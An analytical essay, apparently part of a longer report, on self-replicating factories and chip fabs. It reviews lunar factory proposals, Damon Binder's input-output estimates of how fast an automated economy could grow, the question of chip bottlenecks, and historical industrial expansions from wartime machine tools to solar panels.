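Between the third and fourth generations, the imported share of the lunar industry's electronics falls from 10% to 5%, so the industry can double in size without importing more. Between the fourth and fifth, it falls from 5% to 1%, which allows fivefold growth. In one version of the model, Earth launches 12 tonnes in total and the lunar industry reaches 156 tonnes. In another, which makes parts twice as fast, Earth launches 41 tonnes and the industry reaches 40,000. If the industry never made its own chips, launches would keep growing exponentially, even though each chip weighs very little.

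Metzger and colleagues chose the percentages as targets for their model, so its results aren't evidence that anyone could meet them. They set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories for the lithography machines. They expect that after a few more decades of development, robots will build such machines as easily as people do on Earth, where building them is still difficult. But one laboratory could supply the whole Moon, and its machines would be much simpler than ASML's because the first chips would have far fewer transistors.

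The model's results also depend on the speed of ordinary manufacturing. Commercial 3D printers of the time produced 0.10–0.15 kg of metal or plastic parts an hour, and at that speed a generation could take up to ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues therefore want to print moulds and cast the parts, which is quicker when making thousands of identical parts.

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) proposes a factory without full closure or full automation. Astronauts or remote operators run it, and it makes simple machines while importing the most complicated ones from Earth. The crew has to grow with the factory. If each copy needed five operators, ten doublings would take 5,115 more people, and finding them could be as hard as launching the imports. Shubov estimates that most industrial machines can process their own weight in products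 in a few days. A whole factory takes much longer to copy itself because a part goes through many machines, and most of those machines are not making parts for machines of their own kind.

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a spacecraft that carries a stock of electronics and copies only simpler parts. This removes the need for a supply line but limits the number of descendants. A probe that leaves with enough chips for ten copies will have at most ten descendants, whether it builds them all itself or shares the chips among its offspring.

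Ellery would do without chips. He notes that a modern chip foundry costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes, and he considers it "totally infeasible" to include one in a self-replicating system. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about making transistors on the Moon. Both recommend vacuum tubes, the glass or ceramic devices that electronics relied on before transistors. According to *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery thinks a lunar factory could produce the main materials, which are nickel, tungsten, glass and Kovar (an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt).

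Vacuum tubes can control a motor, and 2,400 of them were enough to build Colossus, a British wartime codebreaking computer. Some useful behaviour needs very little computing. Ellery's group has steered a small robot around obstacles with a circuit of only two artificial neurons. But tubes would be impractical for running large AI models. An AI processor can have more than 100 billion transistors, and replacing each with a 10-gram, one-watt tube would take a million tonnes of tubes and 100 gigawatts of power. A factory controlled by tubes would therefore need either very simple routines or an outside source of intelligence.

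Ellery deliberately keeps one import, salt. His factory needs sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, to make some of its materials. It recycles them, but each new factory needs its own supply, so people on Earth could stop the factories from multiplying by withholding salt.

### What people have built so far

Nobody had built a self-replicating factory when Shubov wrote in 2021. Several projects have achieved part of the task, and they differ mainly in what they start with.

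| Project | What it makes | What it gets from outside |
|---|---|---|
| RepRap, an open-source 3D printer | Its own plastic parts | Metal rods, fasteners, motors, electronics, sensors, plastic |
| Neil Gershenfeld's assembler robots at MIT | Structures and other robots, by joining ready-made blocks | The blocks, with their motors and electronics |
| Minimal Fab, Japan | Small batches of simple chips on half-inch wafers | Its machines, wafers and chemicals |
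| Atomic Semi, United States | Plans to make chips and many of its own tools | Parts and materials for the tools |

RepRap's plastic parts are the easiest to make. Ellery's group tried to print a motor, but the rough surfaces of the printed plastic caused too much friction. The group then used a laser to print the steel layers of a motor core, but had to join them with struts that would let unwanted currents flow. It still had to wind the wire and put the motor together. Even a printer that could print a whole motor would need someone or something to assemble its copy.

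Gershenfeld's robots, by contrast, can assemble parts but not make them. Their blocks carry power and data, so a robot can add blocks to build another robot. This is close to von Neumann's sea of parts, with people supplying the parts. Combining such robots with printers would cover more of the replication process, but the motors and chips would still come from elsewhere.

Minimal Fab keeps each wafer in a sealed container as it moves between machines, so the building needs no cleanroom. The machines are only about 30 cm wide. This design matters for self-replication because it reduces the minimum equipment needed to make a working chip. But it does not make the fab any better at producing equipment, and the tiny wafers are unsuitable for making large numbers of chips cheaply.

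Atomic Semi comes closest to testing whether a fab can help build fabs. Sam Zeloof, who made simple chips in his parents' garage as a teenager, founded it with the chip designer Jim Keller. They want to build a small, fast fab and make its tools themselves so that they can improve the tools quickly, without waiting for a supplier. Even if the plan works, the company would presumably still buy motors, pumps and lenses, so its closure would be higher than TSMC's but far from complete.

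Automating the work inside a factory is a separate achievement from self-replication. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open in 1980, in which robots would make robots under the supervision of 100 people. Fanuc expected to more than quadruple the plant's output with only 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number. Such a plant needs less labour per robot, but the same amount of steel, wire and chips.

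### Which industries a fab needs with it

*Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) analyzes a lunar machine level by level, from the materials it needs, through extraction and purification, to printing the main components. Applying the same method to a fab gives a list of the industries that a self-replicating system would have to include to copy the fab without imports.

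| Industry | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Iron, copper, aluminium, quartz, and rarer elements for chips and lasers |
| Chemicals and gases | Resist, acids, pure gases, plastics, lubricants |
| Metalworking | Frames, vacuum chambers, pumps, bearings, and more machine tools |
| Glass, ceramics and optics | Lenses or mirrors, mask blanks, furnace linings |
| Electrical equipment | Motors, cables, transformers, lasers, sensors |
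| Measuring instruments | Checks on everyone else's work |
| Wafer making | Pure silicon, crystals, polished wafers |
| Fab toolmaking | Lithography, deposition, etching, implanting and inspection machines |
| Fabs, mask shops and packaging plants | Chips for the controls of all these machines |
| Construction | Cement, steel structures, cleanrooms |
| Power, water and transport | Electricity, ultrapure water, deliveries |
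| Labour | Trained people and all they live on, or robots and AI |

Nobody has proved that this is the smallest set, and a clever design might merge some rows. But if you removed any row, the others would use up or wear out something they couldn't replace. Without instrument makers, for example, the set would keep working until its instruments drifted out of adjustment, after which the next generation of mirrors would be worse.

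Each of the twelve industries contains many specialised firms. Scale is another difficulty. If the smallest practical steelworks can supply 100 fabs, a set with one fab and one steelworks has far more steel than it can use. The smallest set that can copy a fab may therefore be much larger than the fab's share of the economy would suggest. Smaller plants like Minimal Fab would help, and so would letting the set sell its surplus and buy other things, but any essential purchase is an import that can limit the set's growth.

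### Old chips or new ones

A designer can shrink the list by choosing simpler chips to control the machines. Older generations of chips need no EUV light, so the set could leave out the tin-droplet source and the most precise mirrors. They also need fewer processing steps. With 300 steps instead of 1,000, a fab could use cruder machines that spoil about three times as many chips at each step and still get the same yield.

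Older chips are good enough for most controllers. Pumps, motors and power supplies already use them, and a shortage of them delayed toolmakers in 2021 and 2022. NASA's team could design its lunar factory around 1980 electronics only because it assumed that clever software would be developed later.

The processors for the robots' AI would be harder to supply. Suppose each robot needs one 800-square-millimetre processor, and a leading-edge fab gets 29 working processors from a wafer. A million robots would then need about 34,000 wafers, or three weeks' output from a fab that starts 50,000 a month. If an older fab could fit only a hundredth as much circuitry into the same area, providing the same amount of circuitry would take about 3.4 million wafers, or almost six years' output at the same rate. The robots would also use much more power, which is a problem for walking robots because they have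 to carry their batteries.

A mixed system would make its own simple chips and import advanced ones to control the robots. On the Moon, it would soon reach the import limit. On Earth the limit is much higher, because a single leading-edge fab can make about 17 million large processors a year. If each robot needed one, a population of a million robots could double every year for five years before it needed more processors than that fab could make. The sixth doubling would need 32 million. This estimate ignores memory, packaging and the data centres that might do some of the robots' computing.

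Simpler chips therefore make most sense for a small system that has to survive on its own. They do much less to expand leading-edge fabs on Earth, because toolmakers can normally get enough chips for their controllers already, and older chips would not help to polish mirrors or train instrument makers. A system meant to multiply leading-edge fabs can use old chips in its pumps and cranes, but it eventually has to make EUV machines or find another way to print such fine patterns.

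## Estimating how fast an automated economy could copy itself

The world economy already contains every industry that a fab depends on, so if we treat the whole economy as the replicator, we don't need to find the smallest set of industries that could copy a fab. We can instead ask how fast the economy would grow if robots and AI did the work and most of the output went into more machinery. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to answer this in the most detail, in a 2026 series that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

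Binder relies on input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise for war. The tables take years to compile, and the latest detailed American set covers 2017.

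### From purchases to a growth rate

Imagine an economy that makes only one good. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents' worth of the good, wears out 5 cents' worth of equipment, and requires 75 cents' worth of equipment to be in place. That leaves 45 cents to turn into new equipment, so

growth rate = (1 − 0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.60 a year

and output doubles about every 1.2 years. Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries at once, with a table of numbers (a matrix) in place of each of the three figures.

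| Matrix | What each entry gives, per dollar of an industry's yearly output | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| A, inputs | Dollars of each product used up, such as steel in cars | 2017 input-output tables |
| B, capital | Dollars of each kind of equipment or building in place | Official estimates of the capital that industries own |
| D, depreciation | Dollars of each kind of capital that wear out in a year | Official rates, typically 10–20% for equipment and 2–4% for structures |

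If all industries grow at the same rate g, and v lists their relative sizes, then

(I − A − D)·v = g·B·v

where I is the matrix that leaves v unchanged. The left side is what the industries have left after replacing everything they used up or wore out. The right side is the new capital they need in order to grow at rate g. Mathematicians call g an eigenvalue and v its eigenvector. Only one solution gives every industry a positive size, and its g is von Neumann's growth rate, the fastest that the economy can sustain.

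The entries are in dollars, but prices do not affect the answer if each industry makes a single product. If the price of steel doubled, each dollar of cars would contain twice as many dollars of steel, but each dollar of steel would need half as much ore and machinery, so the two changes would cancel out. They do not cancel exactly when an industry combines cheap and expensive products, as the electronics industries do.

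### Robots and computers in place of workers

The 2017 economy also used human labour, so Binder adds two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. He assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make and, by working around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers who earn $70,000 a year each. Replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work therefore takes about 10 cents' worth of robots.

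To estimate the cost of replacing human thinking, he uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second may be enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI processors performs about 30 times that many. Since people work only about 2,000 hours a year, one server running all year could replace roughly 130 of them. With its share of the building, power supply and cooling, the server costs $425,000, or about 5 cents per dollar of the yearly wages it replaces.

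Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, so Binder also calculates growth with robots and computing at ten times the cost. With plants running around the clock as in a wartime emergency, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. This reduction of two-fifths is significant, although Binder wrote in August that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. The estimate depends on AI using chips reasonably efficiently.

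### What the calculation gives

The table adds Binder's assumptions one at a time. "Emergency utilization" means plants run day and night but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column allows no stops, so it is a theoretical maximum.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth at current utilization | Growth at emergency utilization | Growth at 168 hours a week |
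|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines, oil and gas wells that need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Lags of one month for equipment and six for structures | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

When the estimate includes lags and costlier mining, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilization and in about nine months if every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

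Running equipment for longer hours speeds up growth because the same equipment produces more, and much of it wears out with age rather than use. In the one-good example, doubling the hours for everything would raise growth from 0.60 to 1.27. Construction, which now works 40 hours a week, could gain a lot, but fabs could gain little because they already run day and night.

The lags are averages, so they are shorter than the two to three years that TSMC needs to build a fab. Builders commit materials gradually, so a building that takes a year ties up the average dollar for about six months. Binder also tests longer delays. If structures took four years to build, for an average lag of two years, growth at emergency utilization would drop from 0.79 to 0.49 before the allowance for mining, which still means doubling in about 17 months.

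Apart from fuel, mining limits growth only slightly. Copper is the bulk metal most likely to run short. Ore mined today typically contains about 0.5% copper, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would have to mine ore with about 0.15%, which would take 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. But the fastest-growing economy consists largely of steel, and iron is plentiful, so the extra capital needed to mine metals reduces growth by only about 0.02.

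Oil is scarcer, with about 1,500 billion barrels still recoverable by Binder's estimate, while he estimates that building a fivefold economy would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. A rapidly growing economy would therefore have to electrify early, and the headline growth rates do not fully reflect the resulting slowdown. At emergency utilization and before accounting for lags, his fully electric economy grows at 0.45 a year with solar panels and batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power, both at the costs projected for 2030. The lag equation reproduces his drop from 0.70 to 0.59 with an average lag of 0.29 years. The same lag reduces the electric economies' growth rates to about 0.40 and 0.44, which means they would double in 19 to 21 months. That fits the August article, in which Binder says electrification would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

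Consumption slows growth further. The last row of the table uses a standard formula for how much a far-sighted planner would save:

growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the discount rate, or how much less people value later consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. The figures in the table fit a discount rate of 10% a year and an η of 1.5. People would then reinvest a little over half of what the economy could reinvest, and output would double every 2.2 years at emergency utilization. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Half of 0.59 would give 28 months, so he presumably assumed longer working hours or fewer costs.

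He thinks rivalry between countries would raise saving. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. Voters who wanted to consume the machines' output might object, and the input-output tables don't show how much a country would choose to save.

Binder checked the free-labour rate against 18 industrial countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. The rates run from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures he considers distorted. The American rate in this comparison is 0.54, so the United States is not unusual. But the list does not include Taiwan or South Korea, where companies make most advanced chips.

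He regards all these rates as conservative, because they assume production methods that firms chose when labour was expensive and people had to be present. Later in the series he removes offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, improves the average plant, builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and lets industries return to older methods. A 1947 steelworks, for example, used more workers but less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. His central estimate for the improved economy is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Some of these changes rest on rough guesses, including limits, taken from an AI model, on how cheaply equipment can be built. Old methods also can't help with chips, so even the version that mixes methods from five different years takes all its robots and computers from the 2017 economy.

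### Other estimates of about a year

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review that Binder cites as consistent with his result, explains why growth on this scale needs no new inventions. In ordinary growth models, extra machines add less and less because there are too few people to use them. If machines can replace people, each new machine adds as much as the last, and

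growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Automating production alone can therefore raise the growth rate and keep it high. Trammell and Korinek treat automated research separately. It could keep growth accelerating, because better technology would also raise output per unit of capital. Their review compares models and does not measure factories, so it supports Binder's reasoning but not his specific numbers.

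Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, use robots instead of national accounts as their starting point. They estimate how soon a population of robots could build the same number of new robots, and also get an initial doubling time of about a year. They divide the process into three stages: AI directs human workers, then autonomous factories make robots, and finally production shifts to nanotechnology. Binder's calculation covers only the second stage.

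*The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, so each doubling of the robot population can take less time than the last. Still, Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than an explosion in AI software and to proceed more slowly, because making a robot takes longer than improving a program.

The agreement is encouraging, but weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated estimates would be. Both estimates assume that machines can do essentially all the work, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his. If a few kinds of work were hard to automate, or a few kinds of machine were hard to copy, both estimates could be too high for the same reason.

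### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow at Binder's maximum rate only if its industries are the right sizes, and today's are not. At emergency utilization and with robots at their estimated cost, the fastest-growing economy would look like this:

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
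| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics, including chips | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

These shares use current prices, which would change a lot, but they show that an economy built for growth makes far more machinery and steel and far fewer consumer goods.

Binder first estimates the transition with a simple model. Investors put a fraction f of national output Y into a fully automated sector every year. The sector also reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows by

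dK/dt = g·K + f·Y

If each dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of capital, the automated sector matches the original economy after

ln(1 + g·k/f) / g years

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because f is inside the logarithm, it has little influence. Investing 13% of output, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, doubles total output in about five years. Investing only 0.1% takes about twelve. A group of determined investors could therefore start an industrial explosion without the rest of the economy joining in, as long as the sector could buy or make every machine it needed.

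The fuller model covers 71 industries, each limited by the capital it already has. A planner maximises growth while keeping people's consumption at least at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, because the present economy makes so little of either. Electricity grows more slowly, because power generation is already a big industry and needs a lot of capital to expand.

Binder measures the size of the economy by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. At emergency utilization, that output first doubles after 2.4 years if new capital works immediately and nearly everything beyond today's consumption goes into growth. If new capital takes half a year to start working and half of output is saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year lag and a 30% saving rate, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Stripping existing houses and shops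 for parts would save a few months at most. The August article gives about four years for the first doubling of electricity and two more for the second.

The writer Vasco Grilo, introducing Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), says that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That is a reasonable reading, because the model starts when AI can already do all the work and assumes that everyone follows the fastest plan.

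### Which industry reproduces most slowly

The growth equation also gives a payback time for each industry. The matrix

M = (I − A − D)⁻¹·B

records how much of every product the economy must make, directly and through suppliers, to add one unit of yearly capacity in each industry. Its diagonal gives the time an industry needs to produce the amount of its own product that its own expansion requires. For electricity, this is how long a power station must run to supply the energy for building another, including the energy that goes into the steel and concrete. No economy that needs an industry can grow faster than 1 divided by that industry's payback time.

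| Industry | Payback time with fossil fuels | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Data-centre computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

These figures leave out the offices and other capital that exist only for human workers, so the growth rate in the fossil-fuel column is higher than 0.79. Every payback time in that column is far shorter than the economy's doubling time because each payback time counts only one product. A steelworks may make enough steel for another steelworks in 18 days, but the new steelworks also needs cranes, motors and a building.

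Solar power is different because builders have to use nearly all the energy a panel requires before it generates any. A modern panel contains enough glass, metal and plastic to survive outdoors for 25 years, which makes sense in a slowly growing economy. In one that doubles every year or two, the panel's later output counts for little because far more panels exist by then. A panel takes 19 months to generate as much energy as was used to make it, so electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, close to the whole economy's rate of 0.48.

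Panels built for rapid growth could be much lighter. Binder sketches a system based on thin plastic film that lasts one year, with iron-air batteries and 1,000 km of power lines. It would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. With its factories and supply-chain delays included, the energy supply could double in about 16 days. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and a battery catalyst that has worked for only hundreds of hours. Still, the design is a good argument that energy need not remain the slowest industry. Even if energy were free, the growth rate in the fossil-fuel column would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine-making and steel would then limit growth.

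The short payback time for data-centre computing does not show that chips are easy to multiply, because it measures only how long a data centre must run to do the computing needed to build another. A fab can also have a short payback time of this kind, even though building more fabs takes years. Toolmakers probably buy less than 1% of the world's chips, so the chip industry makes all the chips in a year's supply of new tools in about three days. Although a long payback time shows that an industry will slow growth, an industry with a short one may slow it too.

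### The dispute over chips

When Binder published the first part of the series, a reader objected that doubling leading-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, and that doing so every year with current technology could be hard. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thought chips might become the bottleneck after about the fourth doubling. Another reader suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to expand.

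Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips would be a small part of the capital in an economy designed to grow, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If fabs take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them. He added that he had not looked into it in detail and that chips might be "hidden within a larger sector".

The input-output tables cover 398 industries, but official capital figures cover only about 70 broader groups, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry the average of its group. Fabs therefore get the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the computer and electronics group, which includes factories that assemble computers. A $25 billion fab that sells $12 billion worth of wafers a year needs about $2 of capital per dollar of annual sales, while an assembly plant needs far less. Makers of chip tools are similarly averaged with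 makers of tractors and excavators in the machinery group.

Chipmakers did not sell chips made with EUV light until 2019, so the 2017 tables include no leading-edge production of today's kind. Binder also assumes a closed economy, one that does not trade. The United States buys its EUV machines from the Netherlands, but the calculation treats them as something American industry could make with its existing methods and suppliers. A closed economy is the right assumption for the world as a whole, but a worldwide calculation would need to describe production at ASML and Zeiss, which American tables don't cover.

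Despite these errors, Binder is probably right that the cost of chips would not prevent rapid growth. Electronics accounts for 6.4% of output at maximum growth. If Binder assumes it needs an average amount of capital per dollar of output, and it actually needs three times as much, the economy's total capital requirement would rise by about 13%. Growth would fall from 0.59 to about 0.52 per year, and the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 1.3. If electronics needed ten times as much capital, the doubling time would be about 1.9 years.

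### Why a cheap input can still hold everything up

An input's share of costs measures how much people pay for it at the current supply, not how much that supply can increase. Suppose a $30,000 robot contains $1,500 worth of chips, or 5% of its cost. If chip prices doubled, the robot would cost 5% more and few buyers would care. But no robot would work without chips, so robot production could not outpace the chip supply for long.

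A speaker in a talk published by the Hoover Institution illustrates this distinction with chips. If chips suddenly become unavailable, everything that uses them is disrupted, however little they cost. Given time, firms can adjust, and the damage comes closer to chips' share of costs. The toolmakers that could not ship machines in 2021 and 2022 because they lacked cheap chips faced the short-run problem.

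Scarcity would also raise chips' share of a robot's cost. Binder estimates that a robot could do about $260,000 worth of work a year. Its buyer would therefore pay $100,000 for the chips if there were no other way to get them, and chips would then make up more than three-quarters of the robot's cost. Such prices would draw chips away from phones and pay for new fabs, and engineers would look for ways to use fewer chips. High prices are a strong reason to expect the supply to grow eventually, but that growth would take time, partly because a mirror that needs 30 rounds of polishing cannot be made quickly.

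Binder's argument about lead times depends on the same distinction. If an economy grows steadily at 0.59 per year and a fab takes 3.25 years to reach full output, the economy will be exp(0.59 × 3.25), or about 6.8, times as large by the time the fab is ready. Builders must therefore start enough fabs for that larger economy. If fabs would be 2% of all capital without the delay, this would add about 12% to the economy's total need for capital, which is a manageable increase.

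However, it has to have started those fabs three years earlier. At the start of an industrial explosion nobody has done so, and extra spending in the first year buys fabs that reach full output in the fourth or fifth. Growth of 0.59 means an increase of 80% a year. To keep pace, ASML would have to raise its output of low-NA EUV machines from about 65 in 2026 to 117 in 2027 and 211 in 2028. It plans to make about 85 and 110 in those years. After four doublings it would be making more than 1,000 a year.

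### When chips might start to limit growth

Machine-making doesn't have to grow in step with AI at first, because AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers. AI used 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, so its share could double three times without any growth in supply. A fourth doubling would need new fabs. Much less memory production could be diverted to AI.

Existing fabs could easily make enough chips for Binder's robots over eight years if his estimate of computing needs is right. His model reaches hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year. If there were 300 million, each using about a quarter of an AI processor while working, they would need about 80 million processors. At 29 working processors per wafer, that is 2.8 million wafers, less than the world's supply of advanced logic wafers in 2025. If robots needed ten times as much computing, they would take 28 million wafers,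 or more than eight years of that supply. AI doing office work would need additional chips. Carlsmith's range of estimates includes both cases, so how soon chips become a bottleneck depends as much on the efficiency of AI as on ASML's output of lithography machines.

A shortage of skilled people could hold up the expansion before that. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that such a shortage makes it unlikely that AI chip factories alone will provide more than 10³⁶ calculations in total by 2034, though they still think production could grow significantly. Binder's calculation removes this limit by assuming that AI can do the work. He also argues that a few remaining human tasks would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This argument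 works for jobs that people can learn quickly, but it is much weaker if the remaining task is correcting EUV mirrors, which takes a decade or more to learn.

The transition model is the relevant evidence for the early years, and Binder said its results made him sceptical of a chip bottleneck. But the model has only 71 industries. It treats fabs, computer makers and instrument makers as one industry that can expand as a whole, so it can't show a shortage of leading-edge chips. A better test would separate fabs, lithography and precision optics, and give each its own capital, lead time and starting capacity.

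Binder's later calculations include some production delays. He allows 90 days for a wafer to pass through an advanced fab and extra time to commission the fab, then assumes that AI could cut both to about a third. He leaves out waiting lists for machines, arguing that they reflect queues rather than build time. That is correct once toolmakers have grown to the right size, but ASML's customers are still trying to order years ahead. In his work on solar power, Binder also concedes that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, and says they are harder to assess from first principles.

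## How fast industries have expanded in practice

Binder estimates that an automated economy would double its output about every year. Several industries have grown that fast without AI, including one that made machines that make machines. Whether their growth supports his estimate depends on where they got their equipment and workers.

### American machine tools, 1939–1943

Machine tools such as lathes, milling machines and grinders equip almost every factory, including those that make machine tools. According to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, American deliveries of machine tools rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives the trade association's lower figure of $775 million for 1941 and forecasts $1.5 billion for 1942, but the industry made about $1.3 billion worth that year, its wartime peak. Output doubled about every 13 months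 on average from 1939 to 1942.

The workforce grew more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943) counts 30,800 workers in January 1939 and an estimated 122,600 four years later, a doubling every two years. Longer hours and higher prices explain some of the difference, and production in other firms' factories explains more. *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), a reprint of a wartime text, describes former makers of printing presses and hoists building machine tools. It also reports that thousands of workers in other plants made parts or complete machines under contract.

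The machine tool industry needed only a small share of its own output to grow. Binder's accounts for 2017 give machine tools a payback time of 29 days. If the wartime figure was similar, doubling every 13 months would have taken about 5% of the industry's output, including the tools its suppliers needed, and left about 95% available for arms plants.

Skilled workers were harder to find. President Roosevelt wanted arms plants to run 168 hours a week, the same number as in Binder's theoretical maximum. Time's *Kokomo's Count* reports that toolmakers ran short of experienced people when they tried to add third and fourth shifts, and that some foremen had to work 70 hours a week.

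The expansion ended because customers had enough tools. In 1943 the War Production Board announced that the country "at last has the machine tools and capital equipment it needs", and many toolmakers were already converting their plants to make munitions. Time's *The Key to Rearmament* reports that after the war the government sold 300,000 surplus tools at 15 cents on the dollar, and production slumped for five years. When the Korean War began, the industry had to recruit skilled workers again.

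A committee of the U.S. Congress later said wartime output had reached more than ten times the prewar average within three years. That seems faster than the rise from 1939 because the prewar average included the Depression, when many machines stood idle. For this reason, *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, part of a history of the mobilisation, rejects the idea of a production "miracle". Some of the early growth came from putting existing machines back to work, which an industry can do only once.

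### Aircraft and the limits of conversion

In 1939 the American aircraft industry employed fewer than 47,000 people and made fewer than 6,000 planes. By its peak in 1944 it employed 2.1 million, according to American Machinist, and made about 96,000 planes that year. The number of planes made per year doubled every 15 months, which understates the growth in output because the average plane became much heavier.

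Aircraft makers got most of this capacity from elsewhere in the economy. Carmakers built their last passenger cars in February 1942, after which Ford, Chrysler and General Motors made aircraft to other companies' designs. Production fell once the armed forces needed fewer planes.

Shipyard employment grew at the same time, from 63,000 in January 1935 to 1.7 million in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1944). At their peaks, the two industries together employed almost 4 million people. Two more doublings of output without higher productivity would have required more than 15 million workers, over a quarter of the civilian workforce.

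The American economy as a whole grew by roughly 90% between 1939 and 1944. It took more than five years to double, even though about one worker in six was unemployed at the start.

### Solar panels since 2005

Solar manufacturing has kept growing for much longer than the wartime industries did. Factories made panels with a total capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts in 2005, 24 in 2010 and more than 600 in 2023. Output doubled about every 16 months in the first five years and about every 34 months after that.

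Solar panel makers at first used leftover silicon from the chip industry and bought production equipment from firms that also served chipmakers. Around 2005 the leftovers ran short, and the spot price of purified silicon rose roughly tenfold before peaking in 2008. Panel output kept growing, partly because manufacturers cut thinner wafers. The high price attracted new silicon producers, particularly in China, and within a few years silicon was plentiful. Chinese firms also learned to make the production equipment.

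Falling costs helped the solar industry keep growing. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) says solar costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of production. At that rate, the eight doublings between 2005 and 2023 would have cut costs by more than 80%, so the same money bought far more panels. In leading-edge chipmaking, by contrast, each new generation makes a wafer of capacity more expensive.

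Growth slowed sharply in 2024. By then, factories could make about twice as many panels as customers were buying, prices fell below many manufacturers' costs, and the large Chinese companies laid off tens of thousands of workers.

### Leading-edge chips

Growth in leading-edge chip capacity is hard to measure because the leading edge keeps moving. Chipmakers began volume production at 7 nm only in 2018, so capacity at 7 nm and below started near zero and grew very fast at first. SEMI (2025) put that capacity at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024, and forecast 982,000 for 2025, 1.16 million for 2026 and 1.4 million for 2028. It also forecast that capacity at 2 nm and below would grow from less than 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2028, doubling about every 2.3 years. Newer generations appear to grow faster, partly because chipmakers move buildings, staff and machines over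 from the previous generation.

TSMC's total capacity avoids this problem, although it includes old generations. The company could make roughly 10 million wafers in 2016 and 17 million in 2024, a rate at which capacity takes about ten years to double. (Both figures convert smaller wafers to their 300 mm equivalent.)

The AI boom has so far increased spending much more than capacity. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026), which covers old and new generations, forecasts that spending on fab equipment will rise by 31% in 2026, to $149 billion, while capacity will rise by only 7%, then by about 8% a year from 2027 through 2029. The gap is even clearer in memory, where SEMI's figures in EMSNow project $57 billion of equipment spending in 2027 but an increase in capacity from only 4.1 million to 4.2 million wafers a month. Most of that money must be going toward replacing or improving existing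 production lines, often so that each wafer holds more memory.

Two years of soaring demand for AI chips barely changed the 300 mm wafer capacity that SEMI forecast for 2026. In March 2023, SEMI expected China to have capacity for 2.4 million wafers a month in 2026, or 25% of the world total, according to EE Journal's *2026 all time high in store for global 300mm semiconductor fab capacity*. That implies a world total of about 9.6 million. The growth rate in SEMI's 2025 forecast implies about 9.7 million for the same year. Such a small change is to be expected, since fabs take three years or more to reach full output.

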